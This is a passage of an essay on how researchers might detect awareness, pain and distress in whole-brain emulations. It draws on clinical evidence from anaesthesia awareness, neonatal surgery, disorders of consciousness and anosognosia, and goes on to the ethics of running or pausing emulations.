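In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a cut-off of 0.31 on the index using 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. The cut-off separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. It also classed 94.7% of minimally conscious patients as conscious. Nine of 43 vegetative patients scored above it too, and may have had a capacity for consciousness that they couldn't express.

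A person with a low value may still be having experiences, even though the index separated the benchmark group perfectly. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) sedated 20 volunteers with the anaesthetic propofol until only a shout and a hard squeeze of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. The researchers woke each volunteer as many as three times and asked what they had experienced. Of 29 interpretable answers, 24 described an experience, often a dream, and five described none. A faster version of the index fell by more than half between waking and sedation, but it was no higher before reports of experience than before reports of none.

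The comparison is weak because it includes only five reports of no experience, and the stimulation ended a minute before each awakening. Some volunteers may also have invented their dreams as they woke, although they did well on a simple test for this. Even so, the number of reported dreams is hard to reconcile with the view that low complexity means no experience. Low complexity may instead mean that people are cut off from their surroundings, or that their experiences are simpler. Bajwa and colleagues recommend not calling low-complexity states unconscious. An emulation team should follow that advice and use the index mainly to detect awareness, since a high value is much more informative than a low one.

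### Awareness under anaesthesia

Many surgical patients receive a muscle relaxant that paralyses them, so if the anaesthetic fails they are awake and cannot say so. In the largest study, the UK's fifth National Audit Project, about one patient in 19,000 reported having been aware. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, splits this figure into one in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and one in 136,000 without. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* also found that the odds of awareness were about 4.6 times as high with these drugs, though with a wide margin of error. Part of the difference probably arises because a patient who can move alerts the anaesthetist, who then gives more anaesthetic.

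Some operations carry a much higher risk of awareness. In *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section* (Sobot Novakovic, Cuk and colleagues, 2023), 12 of the 1,161 women questioned after the operation (1.03%) reported a memory from when they should have been unconscious.

These figures count only people who remember being aware. The isolated forearm technique lets patients respond during the operation. According to *General Anesthesia*, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the muscle relaxant. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, used the technique on 260 patients just after a breathing tube was inserted. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of those squeezed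 again to indicate pain. None of the patients interviewed after surgery remembered it. In a later study by Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2023), *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 11% responded.

The rate of responding is several hundred times the rate of reported awareness in the audit. The two studies measured different things, since the forearm study caught brief responses at a particularly stimulating moment and the audit relied on patients coming forward. But anyone who relied on the forearm patients' memories would have concluded that nothing had happened to them. Brain monitoring might not have helped. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* notes that a few patients can squeeze a hand on command while the EEG from their forehead shows the slow waves and spindles of adequate anaesthesia.

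An emulation team could apply the technique's principle by giving the emulation a way to respond that does not depend on the parts most likely to fail. For instance, the team could read the activity that plans a hand movement directly from the simulated cortex, before it reaches the brainstem and spinal cord. The team would then see an attempt to squeeze even if the emulation had lost its motor pathways.

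### Surgery on newborns

Detecting awareness does not reveal whether the experience is bad. A patient who imagines tennis on request might be in agony, bored or content. Doctors can badly misjudge distress in patients who cannot describe it. Until the late 1980s, they operated on many newborns with a muscle relaxant and little or no pain relief. They did so partly because they reasonably feared that pain-relieving drugs would kill small babies, and partly because many believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain, or that pain didn't matter if the child would not remember it.

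Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987) tested the practice in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*. All 16 babies received a muscle relaxant and the weak anaesthetic nitrous oxide, and half also received the opioid fentanyl. Those not given fentanyl released much more of several stress hormones and had more complications afterwards. In *Halothane-morphine compared with high-dose sufentanil for anesthesia and postoperative analgesia in neonatal cardiac surgery* (1992), Anand and Hickey compared lighter and deeper anaesthesia in 45 newborns. Four of the 15 given lighter anaesthesia died, compared with none of the 30 given deeper anaesthesia.

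The trials showed that withholding pain relief physically harmed the babies, which was enough to help change medical practice before anyone had settled what the babies felt. The trials could not settle that, because stress hormones can rise during surgery even in people who are fully unconscious. An emulation might not provide even this indirect evidence. If the modellers hold its stress hormones at a fixed level, fear and pain cannot raise them.

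Brain scans have since strengthened the case that newborns feel pain. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) lightly poked the feet of ten newborns and ten adults with a blunt-tipped probe. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults also became active in the babies.

But measures of infant pain do not always agree. Newborns often receive a little sugar solution before a blood test because it reduces their grimacing. *Oral sucrose as an analgesic drug for procedural pain in newborn infants* (2010), a randomised trial by Slater, Cornelissen and colleagues, confirmed that babies who received sugar scored lower on a standard pain scale, but their brain response to the heel prick, measured with EEG, was no smaller. The trial cannot show whether the sugar relieved distress without affecting that response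 or only made the babies' faces calmer.

### Pain scales and pain signatures

When adults cannot speak, nurses estimate their pain from how they look and move. The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, designed for patients with disorders of consciousness, gives 0 to 3 points each for movement, sounds and facial expression. Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain in patients with disorders of consciousness*, reported that a total of at least 4 identified 73% of painful stimuli (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 97% of non-painful ones (specificity). The researchers knew whether they had pressed hard on a fingernail or only touched the patient, but they did not know whether the patient felt pain. The scale cannot be used on an emulation without a face, a voice or limbs.

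Brain-based signatures can detect pain without relying on behaviour. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) trained a computer to recognise the pattern of brain activity that accompanies painful heat. In new volunteers, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% sensitivity and specificity, and an opioid weakened it. It was less accurate at separating physical from emotional pain, and misclassified about a quarter of responses when volunteers looked at a photograph of a former partner who had recently rejected them.

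The signature responds to what happens to the body more than to how much pain the person feels. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) pooled 20 placebo studies. The 603 participants reported moderately less pain with a placebo, but the signature hardly changed. *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) describes scans of two people who had never felt pain because of a rare genetic condition. Pinpricks produced activity across the brain areas usually linked to pain, much as they did in four healthy people. That activity is an older and vaguer marker than Wager's signature, so the result does not prove that the signature would fail in the same people.

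Such measures also miss distress unrelated to pain. In the UK audit, patients found paralysis more distressing than any pain they felt. According to Pandit, they recognised pain, but being unable to move was new to them and felt like entombment. Lasting psychological trauma occurred only in patients who had received muscle relaxants. An emulation that wakes without a working body could be in the same situation, and leaving out its pain signals would not help. The audit also suggested that patients suffered less if they understood what was happening to them. A team could easily begin every run with a short spoken explanation, even if the emulation seems unable to hear it.

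### Locked-in patients who say they are happy

Observers can also overestimate distress. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues asked members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome to compare their current wellbeing with the best and worst periods of their lives. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Only 7% wanted euthanasia, although most did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped.

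The true share of happy people may be lower than the survey found. Only about half of the invited members responded, and miserable or isolated people may have been less likely to reply. Most needed someone's help to answer, which could have discouraged complaints. But the survey is good evidence that many people can live contentedly in a condition that most others imagine as unbearable. A team therefore can't conclude that an emulation is suffering just because its situation looks terrible.

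This is little reassurance when planning a first test run. People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, which suggests that many of them adapted over months or years. They also had families, carers and a means of communication. An emulation in its first minute would have had no time to adapt, so it would be more like a surgical patient who wakes up paralysed.

### Using these methods on an emulation

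An emulation would be easier to test than a patient in several ways. A team could read every neuron directly. They could also prepare with the original person before the scan by agreeing on a code for yes, no and "stop", practising it, and recording the person's brain activity as they used it. The emulation would remember the code if its memories had survived, and the team would know what activity to look for in that particular brain.

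The team could also test the critics' explanation of the tennis result by starting two runs from the same saved state. In one, a voice would ask the emulation to imagine tennis. In the other, the voice would mention tennis without asking for anything. A sustained difference in activity in the areas for planning movement would be hard to attribute to the word "tennis" alone. The team would need several pairs of runs, even though reruns raise ethical concerns, because two runs from the same state soon differ for trivial reasons.

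*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that doctors stimulate the cortex directly because a patient's senses and muscles may both be cut off. Measuring complexity would be simpler in an emulation, where the team could make chosen neurons fire without a magnetic coil. Giving a patient 150 pulses at two-second intervals takes five minutes. The team could start 150 runs of the emulation from different saved states and stop each after 300 milliseconds, for a total of 45 simulated seconds. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives a reason to stimulate the emulation even when the team can already see all its activity. Similar activity can occur with and without consciousness, and a disturbance shows how the system would respond as well as what it is doing.

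The cut-off of 0.31 would not automatically apply to an emulation, because it is for a table built from scalp recordings, and a table of individual spikes would give different numbers. The team would have to calculate what scalp electrodes would record from the emulation and compare the result with the original's values when awake, asleep and under anaesthesia.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers calibrated nearly all these measures on people who could report what they felt, or assumed that such people were a fair guide to those who could not. Each measure works because the marker and the experience occur together in an ordinary human brain, but an error in an emulation could change one without the other. The examples in this table are inferences.

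| Error | Likely effect on the marker | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False synchrony from a long time step | Complexity falls because areas respond alike | The emulation might still be aware |
| Many false connections | A pulse spreads irregularly, so complexity rises | Random spread is not the organised exchange that the index is meant to detect |
| Stress hormones held constant | No stress response | Fear could arise without it |
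| Missing opioid receptors | Simulated painkillers leave the pain signature unchanged | The team might blame a faulty signature when the pain is real |
| Faulty wiring in the areas for imagining movement | No response to the tennis request | The emulation might understand and try to comply |

Brain-injured patients raise the same concern to a lesser degree, but researchers can sometimes check their conclusions when a patient recovers and describes the experience. For the first silent emulation, they would have no earlier recoveries to learn from. These measures can indicate whether an emulation resembles a conscious brain in the respects measured, but they cannot settle whether a computer can be conscious at all.

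### What a positive result would mean

Even a good test can be wrong half the time when it reports distress. Suppose that 10% of emulations are distressed, and that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. For 1,000 emulations, the expected results are:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Negative result | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

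Half of the 180 positive results are correct, so an emulation that tests positive has a 50% chance of being in distress. One that tests negative has a chance of 10 in 820, or about 1%. These chances depend heavily on how common distress is among the emulations tested. If half of them were distressed, the chance would be 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one.

No existing test of distress is known to be this accurate in silent adults, let alone in emulations. The fMRI and EEG tests detected only 38% of the patients who followed commands at the bedside. If the distress test also caught 38% of cases and had a specificity of 95%, a negative result would lower the chance of distress only from 10% to about 7%.

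Repeating a test can increase the risk of a false positive if the team treats any positive result as proof. Gorenshtein and colleagues applied one rule to recordings of 639 patients made while no commands were given. After one run, 14.1% of patients tested positive, and 62.9% tested positive at least once in seven runs. If the errors in each run had been independent, the second figure would have been about 65%. An emulation team could easily do hundreds of runs, so it should decide in advance how many it will do and how many positives it will require. It should also apply the whole procedure to recordings made when nobody was asking the emulation anything.

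### Copies that share a fault

Suppose a team makes 20 copies of one emulation, tests each for distress, and gets 20 negative results. If the test missed distress at random in 10% of cases, it would almost never miss it 20 times in a row. But if a wiring gap in the emulation prevents the distress from reaching the region that the test reads, the test will miss it in every copy, so the 20 results provide little more evidence than one.

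The same applies to the number of minds at risk. If 1,000 emulations each came from a separate scan with unrelated errors, a 10% risk of distress would mean about 100 distressed emulations. If they were all copies of one faulty scan running in similar conditions, the average would still be 100, but either almost none or almost all of them would probably be distressed.

A second kind of test helps only if the same fault is unlikely to defeat both. The complexity index and the tennis task both depend on long connections across the cortex, so an aware emulation that lacked those connections could fail both. A team would learn more by pairing one of them with a measure that depends on other parts of the brain, such as how closely activity in the emulation's amygdala and brainstem matches recordings made when the original was frightened. The team could also repeat the tests on a second emulation,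 reconstructed independently from the same scan. This emulation would have different tracing errors but would still lack whatever the scan missed.

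## When an emulation's own report is wrong

The team can ask a talking emulation how it feels, but its answer may be wrong. Some kinds of brain damage leave people fluent and sensible but wrong about their own condition, so that they deny being paralysed or blind. Brain damage can also make people sob without feeling sad. An emulation could mislead the team in the same ways without lying.

### Paralysed people who say they can move

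Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage. In its best-known form, a stroke paralyses someone's left side and the person insists that nothing is wrong. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who did not understand why nobody would help him get up and walk. Asked to show that his left hand worked, he used the right one to pick it up and shake it.

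Doctors often grade patients' awareness of limb weakness from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they mention the weakness when asked generally about their health, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the limb, 2 if they admit it only after an examination shows it, and 3 if they never admit it.

*Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Vocat, Staub and colleagues, 2010) followed 58 people with left-sided weakness after a right-hemisphere stroke. It found anosognosia in 32% within three days, 18% after about a week and 5% after six months. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reports that other estimates for right-hemisphere damage range from 13% to 58%, partly because researchers tested patients at different times and used different criteria.

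The type of test also affects how many cases a team finds. Simioni and colleagues cite a study of people with left-hemisphere damage, many of whom had language problems. An interview identified anosognosia in 10% of those who could take it, while a test using drawings and a visual scale identified it in 40%. A team that only interviewed an emulation could miss anosognosia in the same way.

Unawareness can also begin within moments. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a drug that briefly inactivates one hemisphere and weakens the opposite side of the body. In one study cited by Simioni and colleagues, all eight patients recalled the weakness after the left hemisphere was inactivated, but none recalled it after the right hemisphere was. Later studies found a smaller difference between the hemispheres. These patients resemble a newly started emulation more closely than most stroke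 patients do, because the drug acts suddenly and destroys no tissue.

### Why they don't notice

Joseph Babinski, who named anosognosia in 1914, suspected that patients received no sensation from the paralysed limb and so could not tell that it had stayed still. Vocat and colleagues found that loss of position sense was the best predictor of anosognosia in the first three days, but other researchers have found patients with only one of the two. Neglect is not a full explanation either, since most patients with both neglect and anosognosia still deny the weakness when a doctor shows them the limb on their good side.

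Kenneth Heilman proposed that people notice a failed movement by comparing what they intended with what happened. If the brain no longer forms an intention to move the left arm, there is no mismatch to notice. Researchers tested this by recording from chest muscles, which both hemispheres control. These muscles should tense when the patient tries to move the arm, even if the arm can't move. In one patient the muscles stayed slack, as the theory predicts. In another, muscle activity was normal when the patient imagined using both arms.

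A third explanation is that patients find the truth too painful to accept. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, favours a version in which damage to the right hemisphere makes unpleasant emotions overwhelming. He notes that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded paralysis for years, then apparently ignored it when it happened. However, people paralysed by damage to nerves outside the brain almost never deny it, and Vocat and colleagues found no link between anosognosia and mood or optimism.

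No single cause seems to be enough to make someone unaware of their own paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) compared brain scans of 95 patients with anosognosia and 79 who were paralysed but aware of it. Unawareness was associated with combined damage to three systems: one that monitors movement, one involved in emotion and memory, and one that directs attention to important events. A stroke has to affect all three to cause anosognosia, but an emulation with errors throughout its wiring could have all three faults from the start.

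Anosognosia can also disappear temporarily. Holé and colleagues ran cold water into the left ear of three patients for 30 seconds to stimulate the balance organ. All three then became fully aware of their deficits, although the effect of this treatment lasts only about 15 minutes. The study had no placebo and the assessors knew who had received the water, but earlier studies reported similar recoveries. Simioni and colleagues cite a recovery that lasted two days.

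A paralyzed patient's report of their condition can change completely while the paralysis stays the same. An emulation's answers about itself might likewise depend on seemingly unrelated inputs, such as its simulated balance signals.

### Blind people who say they can see

People with Anton syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but they deny it and often describe things that aren't there. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could recognise objects by touch but not by sight. Five days after he entered hospital, he knew his name, the hospital and the month. He also said he could see, and when doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. On another occasion he misnamed a watch and insisted he was right. The doctors could not rule out delirium as a contributing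 cause.

Blindness alone doesn't produce the denial of blindness seen in Anton syndrome. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after his first strokes and did not deny his loss of sight. He developed Anton syndrome after further strokes five years later.

The invented descriptions are a form of confabulation, in which people say false things without meaning to deceive. Confabulation more often involves false memories. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in a hospital but believed she worked there. She repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients of her own.

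Questions that nobody could answer may not reveal confabulation in an emulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that confabulating patients usually say "I don't know" when asked something like what they did on a particular day many years ago. Their false memories tend to come from real habits. An emulation in its first minute might therefore admit that it doesn't know obscure facts, but sincerely and falsely report that it ate breakfast that morning.

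### What "I feel normal" is worth

Patients with anosognosia often seem to judge their abilities by what they could do before the stroke. An emulation has the memories of an original who could see and walk, so it might report the original's health instead of its own. Unawareness is also most common in patients soon after the stroke, and an emulation would give its first answers at the equivalent stage. Most patients improve over the following weeks, but an emulation without plasticity might not.

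An emulation's report that it feels normal may be only weak evidence that it is intact. As a rough calculation, suppose that 90% of early emulations have a serious fault, and that intact ones say "I feel normal" 95% of the time. If faulty ones say it 32% of the time, which is the rate of anosognosia in the first days after a stroke, the report lowers the chance of a fault from 90% to 75%. If faulty ones say it 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 88%. The true rate for faulty emulations is unknown, but it could easily be higher than in stroke patients, because they usually still have a healthy hemisphere.

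An emulation that correctly reports one fault may still be wrong about another. Vocat and colleagues found that unawareness of paralysis was unrelated to unawareness of neglect, which suggests that the brain monitors different abilities separately.

### Crying without sadness

People with pseudobulbar affect have sudden outbursts of crying or laughing that don't match what they feel, or greatly exceed it. According to *PRISM*, the cause is usually damage to the frontal lobes or to the pathways that control emotional expression, which run from the frontal lobes to the brainstem and cerebellum.

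Pseudobulbar affect is common in some diseases. *Definitions, phenomenology, diagnosis, and management of the disorders of laughter and crying* combines 15 studies of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, and finds the condition in 27.4% of 3,906 patients. *Pseudobulbar Affect Presenting as Hypomania* reports it in one in five people soon after a stroke and one in eight after six months.

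Doctors often mistake the crying in pseudobulbar affect for depression. To tell them apart, they ask what the patient felt and whether the outburst was brief and impossible to stop. They also ask about mood between outbursts, which is often normal in pseudobulbar affect but stays low in depression. Telling them apart this way depends on patients describing their feelings accurately.

Seizures can produce similar behaviour, but laughing and crying seizures are rare. *A clinical evaluation of gelastic and dacrystic seizures* (Bican Demir, Yılmaz Öz and colleagues, 2022) included only 31 patients, seen at specialist centres over about two decades. *Gelastic Seizures in a Patient with Right Gyrus Cinguli Astrocytoma* lists the usual criteria for laughing seizures: the bouts are much alike, nothing outside the patient triggers them, other signs of epilepsy accompany them, and the EEG is abnormal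 between them. Doctors must also exclude other causes of abnormal laughter.

*Laugh-induced seizure* suggests that patients may often laugh without feeling amused because the anterior cingulate helps to produce the movements of laughter, while the base of the temporal lobe processes the emotion. But seizures can also cause real pleasure. Roodakker, Ezra and colleagues (2020), in *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*, describe a patient who had both laughing and ecstatic seizures. The ecstatic seizures stopped after surgeons operated on a growth in the hypothalamus, but returned 11 years later.

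### Pain that doesn't matter and numbness that does

People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but don't seem to mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. The largest group is six stroke patients whom Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. All six could identify a stimulus as painful, yet they did not pull away or become upset. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that five of them did not react to verbal threats either, and that they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Clinicians diagnose the condition by checking that the patient can feel the stimulus and tell sharp from dull, then checking whether the usual reaction to pain is missing.

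The usual explanation is that damage around the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the sensation of pain from emotion. The evidence for this is weak. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the strokes in the 1988 study often extended beyond the insula, and that nobody has replicated the finding. The patient in the newer paper had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other areas important for emotion, and still found pain unpleasant. A team therefore should not assume that an emulation with a faulty insula can't suffer from pain.

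An emulation with pain asymbolia would truthfully say it was in pain. The team would have to ask separately whether the pain bothered it.

Depersonalisation can mislead in the opposite direction. People with it feel detached from themselves, and their surroundings often seem unreal. Many people have had a mild episode, and 1–2% have the chronic form, according to *Neurovisceral phenotypes in the expression of psychiatric symptoms*. Patients typically say they feel little or no emotion, but the condition itself distresses them, and they tend to be very anxious.

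Their bodies may not show this anxiety. The same review describes two people with panic disorder who became depersonalised while researchers were recording the electrical resistance of their skin, which falls when people sweat. The resistance was low during the panic and rose sharply once they became depersonalised, which would have suggested that they had calmed down. Clinicians diagnose depersonalisation mainly by asking patients about the numbness and how they feel about it.

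*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* proposes that pain asymbolia is depersonalisation confined to pain. If so, similar mechanisms can leave one person untroubled and another distressed, and a team that found the mechanism in an emulation could not tell from that alone whether the emulation was untroubled or distressed.

### Reported and actual distress

The table compares what people feel with what their words, faces and voices suggest. Each cell gives a clinical case and what an operator might see if an emulation were in the same state.

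| | Distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Appears distressed | A paralysed man who learned of his paralysis by watching himself on video. The operator sees distress with an obvious cause, and attempts to avoid more videos. | A stroke survivor with pseudobulbar affect. The operator sees sudden sobbing, with a calm mood before and after. |
| Does not appear distressed | A person with depersonalisation. The operator hears "I feel nothing" and sees weak bodily responses. | A person with anosognosia who is unconcerned about being paralysed. The operator hears cheerful answers and sees an arm that doesn't move. |

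Real patients fit the cells less neatly. Pseudobulbar affect embarrasses many people and makes some avoid company, as Finegan, Kleinerova and colleagues (2025) note in *Pseudobulbar affect*. Some patients with anosognosia deny their paralysis but stay in bed, as if they partly knew about it. Clinicians can classify the misleading cases correctly mainly because the patients explain themselves when asked the right question. An emulation that runs for one minute might not have time to be asked and to answer.

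### When the distress comes from a fault

Tracing an emulation's sobbing to a wrong parameter doesn't tell the operator what the emulation feels, so it isn't grounds for dismissing the sobbing as a bug. A fault can cause distress, hide it or imitate it. A seizure in the amygdala causes real terror. Pseudobulbar affect imitates sadness, but it can also cause distress because people dread the next outburst.

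Repairing a fault can also cause distress. The man who watched himself on video was extremely upset afterwards, although his paralysis was no worse, and after several sessions he tried to avoid the treatment. Gainotti also cites research in which people with severe brain injuries became anxious or depressed as their self-awareness recovered. If an emulation is paralysed and unaware of it, the team should try to correct the paralysis before restoring awareness.

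### Checking what an emulation says

Claims about ability are the easiest to check. The team can ask the emulation to raise its arm, or to name an object by sight and then by simulated touch. The team should ask about the ability again after the attempt, because some patients recognise a problem only when they have trouble with a task. It should also test each ability separately and use some tasks that don't depend on language. These tests can't check claims about feelings, such as "I'm not frightened".

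Repeating a question may not reveal an emulation's error, because the emulation can give the same wrong answer each time, as the man with Anton syndrome did when he said he could see. An emulation whose answers change deserves closer attention, since Gainotti reports that changing answers can be a sign that patients know more than they admit.

Showing the emulation a recording of itself may work better. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) describes one patient who immediately and permanently regained awareness of her paralysis after watching herself on video. Others improved too, but one relapsed, and all these studies were very small. The review also includes an experiment in which making patients feel negative emotions improved their awareness. A team that tried this on an emulation would have to weigh the more accurate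 report against the distress caused.

People who knew the original can notice changes that no test covers, such as a joke the original would never have made. Doctors already compare the patient's account with the family's when they assess dementia. But relatives can't observe feelings directly, and they tend to rate the quality of life of someone with dementia lower than the patient does. Relatives of an emulated person might instead rate the emulation too favourably if they badly want it to have worked. The team could reduce this bias by asking them to judge a mix of unlabelled recordings, some of the emulation and some of the original answering similar questions.

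Examining internal activity is the only one of these checks that might reveal a feeling the emulation neither reports nor shows. If the emulation sobs, the team can check whether activity in its emotional areas resembles recordings from the original person when sad, or whether only the areas that control the face and breathing are active. The team can also test Heilman's theory directly by checking whether an emulation that claims to have moved its arm ever formed a plan to move it.

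### Can brain activity overrule a report?

It seems circular to use brain activity to tell someone that their report of pain or fear is wrong, because researchers calibrated the markers of pain and fear on people's own reports.

The best reply is that a marker can be more reliable than any one of the reports used to establish it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. They then used thermometers to correct those feelings. For instance, a deep cellar feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature is about the same. Similarly, if 5% of the reports in a study are wrong for unrelated reasons, a marker can still capture the pattern common to the other 95%. It can then reveal an error in the report of someone whose self-monitoring has failed.

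The reply doesn't work if everyone makes the same mistake. For example, surgical patients have squeezed a hand to signal pain and then forgotten it. A marker based on memories would class those moments as painless. Thermometers also gained support from a theory of heat that didn't depend on anyone's sensations, but there is no comparable agreed theory of consciousness.

For an emulation, the most relevant marker would come from the original, whose reports the team could check against behaviour while the original was healthy. But the team should not automatically trust the marker over the emulation's report. Suppose the emulation says it is calm while activity in its amygdala and brainstem resembles the original's during fear. The report is more doubtful if the wiring map has gaps between those regions and the areas involved in self-monitoring or speech, and the marker is more doubtful if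 the amygdala itself is badly reconstructed. If the team finds neither fault, it has no good reason to favour either, and the emulation may be frightened.

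## Deciding whether to run, pause or stop

A team that can't tell whether an emulation is frightened still has to decide whether to keep it running. Much of the debate about this choice starts from Sandberg's principle of analogy, which is to assume that an emulation can feel whatever its original could, unless there is evidence that it can't. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he added that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, whose makers would have a duty to care for them.

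For faulty emulations, the principle needs one amendment, which is that the original's mental life indicates what the emulation might be able to feel but doesn't set an upper limit. The original may never have had a seizure or a panic attack, so the emulation's worst experiences could be worse than anything in the original's life. Sandberg similarly told Ars Technica that software might be capable of states even worse than suffering.

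### What virtual painkillers would leave untreated

The simplest form of Sandberg's virtual painkiller would block pain signals from the body, but it wouldn't stop pain that begins inside the brain. After a stroke, some people have lasting pain in an uninjured part of the body, and a wiring error in an emulation might cause similar pain. To block it, the team would have to alter brain areas that also contribute to emotion and attention, which would make the emulation less like the original brain.

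Pain may not be the main danger, because other kinds of distress don't require a pain signal. Too much simulated carbon dioxide could cause panic, a seizure in the amygdala could cause dread, and an emulation without a working body could feel trapped.

A virtual sedative would treat more kinds of distress. Benzodiazepines strengthen the effect of GABA, so they reduce anxiety and stop many seizures. But an emulated version would work only if the modellers had reproduced the right receptors. It could also hide the weak inhibition that the test was meant to find, or leave the emulation frightened but too drowsy to report it.

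*On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) argues that suffering may follow when a system is averse to its own state but can't act on that aversion. If so, letting the emulation end the run with a prearranged stop signal could help with fear and breathlessness as well as pain. An emulation might be too confused or panicked to use the signal, so the team would also need other safeguards.

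### Whether to start at all

In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wants researchers to refine the ban as the evidence improves. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes an earlier argument in which he compared the first conscious machines to human infants deliberately engineered to have mental deficits. He wrote that the machines would feel their deficits and have no representative on any ethics committee.

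On Metzinger's account, a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that are bad for it, and experiences those states as real, without recognising them as products of its own processing. Engineers could prevent suffering by reliably removing any one of these conditions. That won't work well for emulations, because a healthy human brain meets all four and removing one would remove much of the person. A fault might weaken one by accident, but the emulation could still suffer, just as people with depersonalisation are distressed despite their disturbed sense of self.

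Bradley and Saad (2025) also argue for delay in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an emulation whose builders set many of her parameters to averages from thousands of brains. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of mostly incoherent processing, then about another million in states like dreaming or psychosis, before she can think clearly.

Emma is fictional, and a team that tested cells and circuits first should need far less trial and error. But Golowasch and colleagues showed that averaging can produce a faulty neuron even from perfect data, and anyone who tunes a whole brain by trial and error will create broken versions. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of choosing a model.

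The philosopher Jonathan Birch favors precautions proportionate to the risk. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he classifies a system as a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, rather than as sentient or not. A sentience candidate has a realistic possibility of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and people know enough about it to design precautions. Birch wants ordinary citizens to help judge which precautions are proportionate.

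*The stakes of AI moral status* recounts the case that opens Birch's book. Kate Bainbridge's doctors assumed she was unconscious and performed procedures on her. When she could communicate again, she described terror and pain, and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape. A human emulation that reached a waking state would almost certainly be a sentience candidate, even if it could not speak. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

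In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks him to explain, for each kind of case, why overlooking sentience should count as a worse mistake than wrongly attributing it. For emulations, the answer depends on the precaution. Pausing an emulation that feels nothing wastes some computing time, but caring for thousands of such emulations for decades would use money that could help people who are certainly suffering.

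Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is more concerned with who would enforce these duties. Emulations would be extremely vulnerable because their operators could withhold anything they need at will. He considers licensing and monitoring, but expects regulators to be as fallible as the scientists they supervise. He also cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He proposes instead that emulations earn money, pay competing agencies to protect them, and leave any agency that serves them badly.

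Chomanski's main proposal would not protect many of the emulations that early tests are likely to produce, because a seizing or silent emulation can't earn money or change agencies. His proposal for emulated animals, which would let other people sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages, suits these emulations better. He acknowledges that this would give the people suing a financial interest in finding abuse. A lawsuit would also come too late to shorten a one-minute run, although the threat of one might make the operator more careful.

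### If a digital computer can't feel anything

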